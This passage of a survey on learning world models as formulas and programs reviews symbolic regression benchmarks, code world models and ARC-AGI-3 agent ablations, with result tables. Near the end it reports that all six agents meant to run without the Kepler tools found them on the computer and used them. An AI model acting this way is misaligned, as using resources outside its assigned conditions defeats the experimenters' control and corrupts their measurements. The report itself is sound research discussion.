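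Once a benchmark is public, developers can tune their programs to it, and a language model may remember famous formulas. LLM-SRBench (2025) therefore has 239 problems that use rewritten or invented equations. The original tests covered only systems based on language models, and the best one got 31.5% of the formulas right. ERBench goes further by keeping its test formulas secret. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that all known methods recover fewer formulas as the formulas become more complex.

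Following SRBench, Kahlmeyer and colleagues count a formula as recovered if it differs from the truth only by a constant offset or a constant factor. By this standard, 80 + 1.2 × mass × speed would count as recovering the robot's power formula, although it predicts twice the true power draw. The standard makes sense for scientists who want to discover the form of a law, but a robot using this formula would return to its charger much too early.

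Symbolic regression fits data closely more often than it recovers the exact formula. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) compares a new method with PySR on 12 standard formulas. The two methods achieved nearly perfect numerical fits equally often, but PySR recovered one formula exactly and the new method recovered nine. *SRCO* (2026) gives results for 120 physics equations. Operon reached an R² above 0.999 (explaining more than 99.9% of the variation) on 58% of them and recovered 40% exactly. The figures were 43% and 36% for PySR, and 15% and 3% for a transformer. In *Func-JEPA* (2026), PySR was given 64 samples from each of 100 noise-free test functions. It fitted the samples accurately but recovered only 3% of the functions exactly.

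Searches can miss the true formula because very different formulas can give almost the same numbers. Kahlmeyer and colleagues note that nobody could distinguish x² from x² + log x when x is large and the data are slightly noisy. Rewarding small errors therefore does not favour the true formula over a good imitation. Some of the failures may also be scoring mistakes, because computer algebra systems sometimes miss that two expressions are equivalent. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) abandoned algebraic checks after finding too many false negatives, whereas Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that algebraic and numerical checks gave the same results.

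Noise makes exact recovery much harder. In *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026), the recovery rates of PySR and GOMEA, another genetic program, fell towards zero on noisy data, probably because both rely heavily on fitting error. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) shows how noise and the number of variables affect accuracy. The table gives the share of problems each method solved, judged by accuracy rather than exact recovery. The first two result columns cover 14 equations from small dynamical systems with two variables each. RASR is the paper's own transformer-based method, and Flash-ANSR is another neural method.

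| Method | Two variables, no noise | Two variables, 10% noise | Up to five variables, no noise | Six or more variables, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | 99.3% | 65.0% | 86.7% | 22.1% |
| Flash-ANSR | not given | 41.4% | 92.2% | 70.0% |
| Operon | 86.4% | 5.0% | 90.4% | 47.1% |

No method in the table is best in all conditions. RASR handles noise best but does worst with many variables. Noise also made some formulas longer. On a set of physics equations, Operon's formulas grew from 70 to 89 nodes as they began to fit the noise, while RASR's stayed at 34. An engineer can check what each part of a seven-node formula means, but an 89-node formula is more like a small program with no names to explain its parts. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, point out that researchers usually measure interpretability by expression size. Some of the most accurate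 methods score rather badly on that measure.

### Few variables, already measured

The best argument for formulas over neural networks is that they can predict better outside the training data. For example, Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted a polynomial and a PySR formula to the first 35 minutes of an object cooling to room temperature. Both matched those data well, but the polynomial then predicted that the object would become colder than the room, while the PySR formula's later predictions were much more sensible. However, a simple law exists here, and PySR came close to it. A formula that matches the law only on the training data can fail just as badly as a polynomial, as the competing formulas for the expansion of the universe show.

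Learned formulas can also be used to control systems. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. In 2018 Eurika Kaiser, Nathan Kutz and Steven Brunton used SINDy to learn the models for this method and tested it on several simulated systems, including an aircraft. The SINDy models needed less data and computation than neural networks and were more robust to noise. These systems had a few variables, which the researchers could measure directly.

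An engineer could work out on paper what the equation dv/dt = 2u − 0.5v implies and compare it with a test on the warehouse floor. For example, if full braking means u = −1, a robot moving at 1 metre per second should stop after 0.45 seconds and 21 centimetres. The engineer could compute the same two numbers with a neural network, but could not see which term they came from.

However, the equation contains only what somebody chose to measure and include. Suppose a full load halves the effect of the motor. The robot then needs 38 centimetres to stop, and the equation is wrong by 17 centimetres because it leaves out the load. An engineer who suspects that load matters can easily add it. If the log consisted of camera images, somebody would first have to turn hundreds of thousands of pixel values into a position, a speed and a load, which symbolic regression does not do.

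## Can whole environments be learned as programs, and do they predict better than neural networks?

The warehouse has shelves, loads and batteries, so modelling it takes a program rather than a single formula. Blind search through Python programs is hopeless, but a large language model can write a plausible program in seconds, and a computer can then test it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from asking a language model to predict each step itself. Once written, the program runs the simulation without the language model.

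### Propose, run, repair

Suppose an engineer gives a language model some of the robot's logged transitions and asks for a `step` function. The system runs the first draft on every logged state and action and compares each output with the logged next state. If the draft subtracts one unit of charge for every move, it gets every loaded move wrong. The system sends the language model one of these errors, such as a loaded move where the log shows 48 units of charge left and the program predicts 49, and asks for a corrected version. It repeats this until the program reproduces every logged transition or it reaches its limit on calls to the language model.

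A repair can break something that worked before, so most systems keep several versions. Tang, Key and Ellis introduced one such system in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (2024). WorldCoder stores its versions in a tree and picks the next one to repair partly at random, favouring versions that are accurate or that it has rarely tried to repair. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), Nicola Dainese and colleagues describe GIF-MCTS, in which a language model edits a Python class that represents the environment. GIF-MCTS decides which edit to build on using Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on the branches that have scored best so far. Dainese and colleagues predict that this approach will lead to fast and interpretable agents.

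WorldCoder collects its own data by acting, and its program must both explain that data and predict that some plan leads to a reward. The second condition gives the agent a reason to explore, since a planner would have no goal to pursue if the program made every reward unreachable. On small grid worlds, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning. But an auditor who read the program early on might find rules about rewards that no evidence supports yet.

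### Hundreds of small programs

WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS each look for a single program that covers the whole environment, which becomes hard as environments get more complicated. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses hundreds of small programs, called experts, that each describe one regularity. In a video game, one expert might contain the rule that a player who touches a skull dies, and another the rule that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2.

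The system turns each expert into a probability distribution. If the expert sets a value, that value gets most of the probability, and the alternatives get a little. If the expert has nothing to set, every value is equally likely. The system then multiplies the distributions together, raising each to the power of a weight θ:

p(next | history) ∝ p₁(next | history)^θ₁ × p₂(next | history)^θ₂ × …

Suppose one expert for the warehouse predicts that a move uses 1 unit of charge, with weight 1, and another predicts that a loaded move uses 2 units, with weight 2. The possible values are 0, 1 and 2, and each expert gives 90% to its own value and 5% to each of the others. For an unloaded move, the second expert has no effect, so the model predicts 1 unit with 90% probability. For a loaded move, the model raises each expert's probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which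 gives 0.05 × 0.9² = 0.0405 for 2 units, 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.00225 for 1 unit and 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125 for none. Dividing by the total gives about 94% for 2 units. With equal weights, the model would give 1 and 2 units about 49% each.

This helps learning because the system can add an exception without rewriting the general rule, although it makes the model harder to audit. The first expert is wrong about loaded moves, yet the model as a whole predicts them correctly, so an auditor cannot tell what the model predicts by reading one expert. The auditor also has to find every other expert that affects the same value and compare the weights.

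To create the experts, the system shows short stretches of play to a language model (GPT-4o), which proposes explanations in plain English and then writes a Python function for each. An optimiser sets the experts' weights to make the recorded play as probable as possible, with a penalty on the weights' total size, and the system deletes experts with a weight below 0.01. Each weight is an exponent on an expert's probability, so an expert with a weight of zero has no effect. The system repeats these steps as it collects more play. It also learns hard constraints, such as where a player's body can be relative to a rope, and excludes frames that satisfy none of them.

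Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. For each game, it had a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and up to 3,000 further steps of play. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions. They also made a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a new layout, and gave no demonstrations for these versions. The Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scores only if it collects a key.

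| Agent | Pong | Pong, altered | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World did best of all the agents with little data, but it still lost at Pong by about 21 points to 9. PPO overtook it after more than a million steps and won easily after 20 million. PoE-World collected the key in both the original Montezuma's Revenge and an altered version, while PPO never did. PoE-World's perfect scores of 100 don't reflect some failures. The researchers ran the planner three times on each learned model, and only five of nine attempts succeeded in the original game and four of nine in the altered one.

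These scores don't show that programs predict better than neural networks, because PPO does not predict the next frame. In the direct test of prediction, on random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted all the moving objects correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. For a comparison with neural networks, Piriyakulkij and colleagues only cite earlier work on Diamond, a network that generates game frames. After almost 100 hours of play, Diamond's predictions still included players walking through walls.

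WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines. It let the player fly around the map and fire bullets, neither of which the game allows. PoE-World's program had more than 4,000 lines and captured how platforms and ladders restrict movement. The shorter program would be much quicker to read, and an auditor who knew the game would soon see that it was wrong, but a planner needs the longer one.

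Both systems learned from a list of objects with their positions and speeds, not from pixels. A tool called OCAtari made the list by reading the game's memory. It was unreliable enough that the researchers had to correct it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two games. In a real warehouse, mistakes in such a list would not appear in the code.

### Programs for board and card games

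Games with written rules avoid the problem of perception. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in ordinary language and records of five plays of that game. The model had to write functions for the legal moves, the next state, the score and, in card games, what each player can see. The system turned every recorded transition into a set of tests and repaired the code until the code passed them all or the system had used up 500 calls to the model.

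The researchers then checked the programs on 10,000 transitions from other games. They found correct programs for all five games in which players see everything, including a chess variant they had invented. For four of the five games with hidden information, the programs were at least 98% accurate. The exception was gin rummy, whose program passed only 78% of its own tests after 500 calls. For its accuracy on new transitions, the paper gives 75% in one place and 79% in another. Lehrach and colleagues suspect the cause is the game's scoring, which has several stages and is hard to infer from a few records.

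The program for Bargaining, a negotiation game, passed every test but got 1.7% of the new transitions wrong. Five records evidently did not cover all the rules. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) finds that high accuracy on random play does not guarantee that a program is good enough to play with.

For each move, a planner used the program to simulate 1,000 continuations. In the five fully visible games, it played about as well as it did with the game's true code. It also matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games. One of the nine was gin rummy, where the program was poor but Gemini often forfeited by failing to make a valid move. Lehrach and colleagues didn't test the planner with a neural world model, so the results only compare planning with a program to Gemini choosing moves without the planner.

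In the harder version of the card games, the records never reveal the hidden cards. The language model writes a second function that guesses a hidden history from what one player saw, and the program has to reproduce the player's observations from that guess. These programs were less accurate, but the agent's play did not get much worse. Its play improved in the invented card game Hand of War, possibly because the language model was free to use a simpler state. The hidden variables in such a program have to account for the observations but need not match the real cards, so an auditor should be cautious with it.

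### How errors accumulate in a rollout

The main theoretical argument for programs is that a correct program makes no errors, so its rollouts stay correct at any length. If a model instead has an independent probability ε of error at each step, its chance of a correct rollout over t steps is (1 − ε)^t. For an even chance of a correct rollout, ε can be at most 3.4% over 20 steps and at most 0.07% over 1,000 steps.

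In the OpenWorld experiments, Schwoebel and colleagues measured how fast errors accumulate in three simulated worlds. In one, a software project with a backlog, technical debt and bugs, a language model that predicted each next state got 60% of individual test transitions wrong. If each step failed independently at that rate, the first error would come at about step 1.7 on average, and about one in 90 million 20-step rollouts would be correct. In eight actual rollouts, the first error came at step 1.4 on average. In another world, it didn't come until step 11. The language model completed none of the 24 rollouts across the three worlds, while the programs completed all of them.

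The 24 successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the language model wrote only one program for each of the three worlds. The experiment tested each program eight times, and a correct program will pass every time.

The formula is also a poor description of a faulty program, because the program's errors are not independent. The battery fault in the warehouse code directly affects 0.5% of states, so the formula gives a 20-step rollout a 90% chance of being correct. But an unloaded trip never triggers the fault, while every 20-step loaded trip that starts from an odd charge below 40 does. An auditor of a program needs to know which situations trigger an error, and an average error rate doesn't show this.

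Exact rollouts aren't always necessary either. PoE-World predicted 31% of frames in Montezuma's Revenge exactly, which by the formula would make only about 0.3% of five-step rollouts exact. Its planner still reached the key in more than half of attempts, because it could replan when a plan stopped working. The hard constraints raised its success rate from two in nine to five in nine but barely changed single-frame accuracy. They seem to have made wrong predictions less absurd, which can help a planner more than a few more exact predictions would.

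### Written rules or recorded transitions

Schwoebel and colleagues also trained a small neural network on 10,000 random transitions from the software-project world. It predicted 50% of the test transitions correctly, and 0% when the numbers in the state were ten times larger than in training. The program got 100% in both cases. However, the language model wrote the program from a statement of the rules, while the network learned them from data. The researchers also developed the OpenWorld framework, designed the test worlds and ran the comparison.

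The researchers also ran a fairer test, in which they gave the language model 1,000 transitions and no rules, and trained the other methods on the same data.

| Method | Evidence | Correct on ordinary states | Correct on values ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Written rules | 100% | 100% |
| Program | 1,000 transitions | 43% | 43% |
| Neural network | 1,000 transitions | 40% | 0% |
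| Copying the nearest recorded transition | 1,000 transitions | 17% | 0% |

On ordinary states, the program was barely better than the network. Most of its advantage in the first test came from the written rules. Its advantage on larger values came instead from the fact that a rule such as `charge - 2` works as well for a charge of 500 as for 50, while the network had never seen such numbers. This is good evidence that programs extrapolate better when the environment follows simple arithmetic. But a program that is right 43% of the time is of little use to a planner, even if it is equally accurate everywhere.

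Larger language models did no better. One with 30 billion parameters reproduced about 90% of the transitions it had seen but got only 33% of the test transitions right. The researchers attribute this to the data. In this world, the number of new bugs is the debt divided by 4, rounded down. If the debt never exceeds 3 in the log, dividing by 4 and dividing by 5 both give zero, so no method could tell the two rules apart.

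Choosing which actions to take helps identify the hidden rule. In a further experiment, Schwoebel and colleagues listed 108 candidate rules and eliminated those whose predictions didn't match what happened. With random actions, the method took 14.7 transitions on average and never identified two of the five hidden rules. With a policy that deliberately built up debt and picked the action for which the remaining candidates' predictions differed most, it took 11.2 transitions and identified all five. The candidates included the true rule, which engineers can't count on in a real environment.

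Synthesis from written rules also has limits. Programs written by a language model with 7 billion parameters were 100% accurate for worlds with four interacting rules, 53% with eight, 25% with twelve and 15% with sixteen. That model is very small by current standards, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no trouble with a chess variant, so the limit of about eight rules probably doesn't apply to stronger models. Gin rummy suggests that stronger models have limits too. Schwoebel and colleagues recommend writing the rules separately and combining them, much as PoE-World does.

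They also tried an easy way to find errors when nobody has the true rules, by having a language model write the program several times and comparing the results. On 30 stored programs, every disagreement with the majority was an error, and there were no other errors. This would be very useful to an auditor, since a computer could pick out the doubtful cases. The method fails if the language model misreads an ambiguous rule the same way in most of the programs, or if the instructions leave out a rule, since every program would then lack it.

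Planning also worked much better with a correct program than with the language model's own predictions. Planning three steps ahead with the program scored 7.5, the same as with the true rules, while random actions scored 3.8. Planning two steps ahead with the language model's predictions scored 0, partly because the software couldn't read some of its replies. The program ran at about 15,000 steps per second and the language model at one step every three seconds.

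### A neural network trained on the same logs

*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison in seven text environments, where an agent types commands such as "open drawer" and reads the result. They include mazes, household tasks, online shopping and the word game Wordle. The system is given only logs of commands and replies. The language model writes a program that keeps track of what the agent has reason to believe, predicts how a command changes this and produces the text of the reply. A repaired program replaces the current one only if it makes fewer errors on a separate set of logs, which blocks repairs that only memorise the examples.

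The neural predictor was Word2World, a language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the training logs. Bai and colleagues scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the real reply. With equal data, Word2World averaged 0.85 and the best program averaged 0.70. Where replies followed a few strict rules, the programs did about as well as the network, as in the mazes and a crafting game, or better, as in Wordle, where they scored 0.72 against 0.60. The network did much better in a simulated science laboratory, scoring 0.96 against 0.69.

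The ranking changed when the researchers used the predictions to choose actions. For each turn, a language model proposed commands, the world model predicted the reply to each, and a language model picked one. The average success rate was 76.4% with the simpler version of PatchWorld and 63.5% with Word2World. An agent without any world model succeeded 74.4% of the time, so PatchWorld's program helped little. Word2World's network seems to have made the agent's choices worse, even though its predictions were closer to the real text.

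A second version of PatchWorld adds a table of replies copied from the training logs and uses it whenever the same situation comes up. The table raised the word-overlap score from 0.57 to 0.69 but lowered the success rate to 72.9%. Predicting how the results of two actions would differ is a separate skill from matching the wording of a reply. It is usually more important for a safety review, because a reviewer wants to know what would happen if the robot turned left instead of right.

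These programs also lost their advantage over long rollouts. When each method had to continue from its own predictions, the score of a language model predicting directly fell from 0.64 at the first step to 0.59 at the fifth. The version of PatchWorld with the copied replies fell from 0.69 to 0.58, and the simpler version fell from 0.56 to either 0.31 or 0.40 (the paper's table and text give different figures). A program avoids compounding errors only if it is correct, and the predictions of a somewhat wrong program can deteriorate faster than a language model's.

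PatchWorld needs much less computation to run than direct prediction. It makes 17 to 28 calls to a language model to write and repair the program for an environment and none to make predictions afterwards, whereas direct prediction used about 64,000 tokens per task. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that running code gives the same result every time, which makes exact replay and formal verification possible. Both help an auditor even when the program is less accurate than a neural network.

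### Finding out how a world works

All of these systems depend on what the logs contain. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, which tests how well people and AI models gather evidence themselves. The benchmark has 129 tasks set in 43 small grid worlds, some with growing plants or random events. Participants first explore a world without a goal. They then have to fill in a hidden part of a frame, notice when a rule changes or reach a target arrangement.

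People scored 90.2%, compared with 39.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best AI model tested, and 27.5% for the earlier model o3. The researchers collected 20 attempts at each task from 517 participants and used the 80th percentile as the human score, rather than the average, to exclude people who were not trying. Each AI model had one attempt. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap. The models acted directly, without writing a program, so the scores don't measure how well programs predict.

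The exploration data are more relevant here, because no search for programs can recover a rule that nobody triggered. The worlds are programs written in a language called Autumn, so the researchers could count the conditional rules each participant triggered. People triggered 92.5% of them, and the five models in the main study triggered between 69% and 83%. People also restarted the worlds more often than the models did, and tended to repeat similar actions after a restart, as someone would when testing a hypothesis.

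Warrier and colleagues also tested a simple agent that had the true program for every world. It detected changes by comparing simulations under random actions, and its planning search stopped after ten steps. It scored below people on all three kinds of task, so having a perfect model of the environment was not enough to match them. An auditor who had perfect code but only a few crude tests to run on it would be limited in the same way.

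### Did any of these systems minimise description length?

None of them did. They produce code, and they choose between programs by how well the programs pass tests.

| System | Evidence | What the search rewards |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | The agent's own interactions | Accuracy, and a plan that leads to reward |
| GIF-MCTS | A description and recorded transitions | Accuracy |
| PoE-World | A demonstration and later play | Probability of the recorded play, with small weights |
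| Code world models for games | Written rules and five recorded games | Share of tests passed |
| OpenWorld | Written rules | Valid form and no broken invariants |
| PatchWorld | Text logs | Fewer and less serious errors |

PoE-World comes closest to choosing the shortest description, because its penalty pushes the experts' weights towards zero and the system then deletes the experts with the smallest weights. But the penalty depends only on the weights, so a 300-line expert receives the same penalty as a three-line expert with the same weight. AutumnBench doesn't search for programs, because its developers wrote them.

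The language model tends to write code like programmers do, so it is much more likely to propose a general rule about shelves than a list of a thousand special cases. In MDL terms, it samples programs that are short under an encoding based on human habits. However, when two programs pass the same tests, the loop has no step that favors the shorter one.

Requiring a program to pass every test can make the description longer. If one entry in a log of 1,000 transitions is a sensor error, an MDL description can include it as an exception for about 13 bits, ten for its position and three for the correction. A repair loop that requires 100% accuracy has to put the error into the program, where a line of 50 characters takes 400 bits as plain text. An auditor would then have to work out whether that line is a real rule.

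Strict compression could also have rejected the most impressive of these models. At 30 characters a line, PoE-World's 4,000 lines take about 960,000 bits as plain text. The system saw fewer than 4,000 frames of Montezuma's Revenge, and even at a generous 100 bits per frame, listing them takes less than 400,000 bits. MDL would prefer the list, even though only the program can play a new layout. At one bit per character, roughly the rate a good language model achieves on ordinary text, the program shrinks to 120,000 bits, and MDL could well prefer it. Whether MDL keeps the program thus depends on whether the sender and receiver already share a language model, including what it has learned about how games usually work.

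## Does pressure to simplify improve the programs that AI agents write?

An engineer who can't minimise description length directly can still ask a language model to simplify its code. Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at SingularityNET, tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 abstract games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players see a coloured grid and a list of permitted actions but aren't told the rules or the goal. In one game, described in *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026), clicking a tile changes it to the next colour in a sequence. The level ends when every tile has the colour indicated by a neighbouring square, and players have to work out both facts by clicking.

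The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, rewards completing levels in few actions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 people who played the games in controlled conditions. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. An agent scores about 100 if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. Exploring uses up actions and lowers the score, so a good world model should help.

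### An agent that keeps tidying its code

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of each game as it plays. The agent replays its recorded moves through the model, corrects the model where the results don't match, and uses it to plan. A simple control program regularly interrupts the agent and prompts it to replace special cases with shared rules. Rodionov calls this a practical proxy for MDL, since the agent never calculates a description length.

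Such an agent, if it learned about the warehouse by bumping into things, might write a separate line for each collision, such as one for a shelf at column 4, row 7. A request to simplify could lead it to write a single rule that shelves block movement, with their positions in a list, and that rule would still work after someone moved the shelves. But the agent could also merge too much. If a shelf and a closed door had each stopped the robot once, a rule that treated them alike would fit the log but be wrong as soon as the door opened.

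The agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1 with GPT-5.5, compared with 8 games and a score of 41.3 with the older GPT-5.4. The agent combined code, simplification and replay checks, so these results do not show which of them helped.

### Adding one requirement at a time

Rodionov therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that compares versions of a system with different parts included. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification …?* (2026), he compared four variants:

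- The text variant has to keep a written description of the game. It can run Python snippets but doesn't have to maintain a program.
- The program variant also has to maintain a runnable model and planning code.
- The simplified variant adds the requests to simplify. After the early stages, each round consists of three requests about the model and one about the planner.
- The verified variant adds fixed templates, programs that replay the recorded moves, and an instruction to reproduce every recorded frame exactly.

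Rodionov ran each variant with two language models at two levels of reasoning effort. Each combination of variant, model and effort level played each of the 25 public games once, for a total of 400 playthroughs. The table gives the average score, with token use in brackets. Token use is in millions, weighted so that text the model reads counts for less than text it writes.

| Language model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Verified |
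|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | 39.2 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | 53.7 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | 65.6 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | 74.8 (222) |

The simplified variant scored 3.4 to 8.4 points higher than the program variant in three of the four settings, and 2.9 points lower in the weakest setting. Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting might harm an agent that has not yet formed a stable model. But in the weakest setting the simplified variant left 88 of the 183 levels unsolved, compared with 92 for the program variant, so the evidence of harm is weak.

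The benefit of simplification looks smaller when compared with the text variant. With GPT-5.5, having to maintain a program lowered the score by 7.7 points at high effort and 2.8 at extra-high effort, and simplification did little more than make up for that loss. Only GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort did much better with a simplified program than with text.

The verified variant scored highest in every setting, sometimes by less than a point. It combines the requests to simplify with the templates and replay programs. Rodionov didn't test verification without simplification, so it's unclear from these results how much of the variant's lead came from the replay checks.

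### Simpler code or more thinking?

The simplified variant used 1.7 to 2.6 times as many tokens as the program variant. Each request to simplify gave the agent another turn to think about its model, and more thinking helped every variant. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, adding these requests raised the score by 7.2 points and used 84 million more tokens. Switching to extra-high effort without the requests raised it by 18.5 points and used 20 million more. Rodionov did not include a better control, which would send just as many extra requests but ask the agent to review its model without simplifying it.

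The single playthroughs are another problem. In one game, the verified variant with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 4.8, although it scored between 48 and 100 on that game in the other three settings. An 85-point change in one game's score moves the 25-game average by 3.4 points, as much as the smallest gain from simplification. Even if simplification had no effect, it would score higher in at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time. The two larger gains, of 7 and 8 points, are harder to dismiss as chance, but they need repeating.

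The study also provides little evidence about compression, because the requests set no numerical target. An agent could follow them and end up with a longer program, since one general rule may take more code than the two special cases it replaces. Rodionov compared scores, unsolved levels, actions and costs, but did not report whether the requests made the programs shorter or whether anyone found the programs easier to follow. Other researchers could measure the programs and ask people to read them, because he archived the complete files of every run, including the agents' programs.

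In a follow-up with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, Rodionov compared only the text and verified variants.

| Variant and effort | Score | Levels unsolved | Actions | Cost (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, extra high | 92.3 | 5 | not given | 32 |
| Verified, extra high | 99.0 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Text, maximum | 96.0 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Verified, maximum | 98.8 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

At maximum effort, the text variant finished every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. Rodionov concludes that this model needed none of the three requirements to complete the public games efficiently. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games became public, so its training data may have included them. Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games from the agent, but a language model could still recognise a game from its appearance.

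### Imposing a structure on the code

Courtis and colleagues tested a different kind of pressure by telling the language model how to organise its program. Their system, OPINE-World, keeps a Python model, notes in plain language, and a record of what each action has done to each type of object. If the same action has had different effects in what looks like the same situation, the Python model may be missing a distinction, and the agent looks for it.

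To test code structure, the researchers gave every version the same record of 757 actions from one game, so that differences in exploration could not affect the result. Each version wrote five programs, which the researchers tested on transitions from 100,000 random trajectories that the language model had not seen.

They also measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches scores 1, and each condition adds 1, so the short warehouse function scores 4. The last column shows the score of each program's most complex function, averaged over the five programs.

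| Version | Exact predictions | Lines of code | Functions | Highest complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, flexible structure | 83.9% | 1,004 | 61 | 38 |
| All rules in one function | 73.2% | 915 | 18 | 257 |
| Separate rules for each object type | 64.4% | 1,107 | 71 | 49 |
| No record of effects, free structure | 71.6% | 949 | 48 | 52 |
| No plain-language notes | 66.9% | 709 | 71 | 41 |

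The shortest programs were among the least accurate, and so were those with separate rules for each object type, even though they score as simple on the complexity measure. Courtis and colleagues explain that some effects involve several objects and don't belong to any one of them. If two robots meet in an aisle and one has to wait, for example, that rule fits awkwardly into the code for either robot. Language models that had to assign such rules to a single object type sometimes chose the wrong types early, and these took a lot of work to fix.

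These differences are only suggestive, because each version was run only five times on a single game, and accuracy varied between runs by 9 to 24 points, depending on the version. The full system also had the record of effects, so its lead may not come from code structure alone.

The results on revising a program are clearer and probably more useful to an auditor. The researchers changed which way doors slide in the game and had the language model repair its program. Over ten repairs, the full system changed 4.8 lines on average, compared with 230 for the version with separate object types and 314 for the version with one big function. A reviewer who had already approved the program could check five changed lines in minutes, but 314 would mean reviewing nearly half the program again. When the researchers changed a global timer instead, the averages were 100, 145 and 164 lines, and the differences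 were no longer statistically clear. Description length doesn't measure how much of a program a revision changes, which affects how much work every later audit takes.

Across all the benchmark's public games, OPINE-World scored 84.3 with GPT-5.5 and 78.4 with Claude Opus 4.8. Without the record of effects, the Claude version scored 58.2. In the nine games where the two Claude versions finished different numbers of levels, the full system encountered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Both wrote rules for nearly all the effects they encountered, so the reduced version mainly lacked evidence.

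*Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes a similar failure in another agent that writes a program for each game. In one game, according to the agent's notes, its program reproduced 4,655 of 4,670 recorded moves. The agent searched about 410 million arrangements for a solution and found none, because the program lacked a rule for how a falling object is deflected. The agent discovered the rule only after it received the frames of the game's animations.

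### Where the benchmark stands

According to Rodionov's first paper, the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, all from November. The list does not give the test conditions for each score, which make a large difference.

ARC Prize tests models with two harnesses, which are software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, for about $19,000. Both scores are for the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does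 not publish. GPT-6's entry on the results list matches the higher score.

Scores on the public games are not comparable with these. GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level in Rodionov's follow-up. It scored 7.8% in the official test, where the harness discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Kepler scored 100 on the public games with Claude Opus 5, but that score comes from replaying final solutions after the agent had practised on the same games. Wu also couldn't measure how much the Kepler software had contributed, because all six agents that were meant to work without its tools found them on the computer and used them.

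Other systems reached or came close to the same top score without maintaining a program. Wu cites VISTA, from MIT, which looks at images of the game, reasons in ordinary language and also scored 100 with Claude Opus 5. An ordinary coding agent with an 11-line prompt scored 96.2. Agents still often write programs as they work. In a separate test where it could run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own maze solver, a model of moving guards, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

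The evidence on elaborate harnesses is mixed. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, a software vendor's page, cites research on a method that keeps the history in a searchable log. In that research, the method scored about as well as two specialised harnesses, WorldModeler and Schema, and used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. In the ARC Prize 2026 competition, one of the entries honoured at the first milestone got its best score with all its extra machinery switched off (ARC Prize, 2026). *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent whose score on hidden games rose from 5.14 to 5.65 when it could submit a whole plan with an optional world model to check it. The same change also merged two tools into one, so the world model may not have caused the gain.

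### A readable model as a choice

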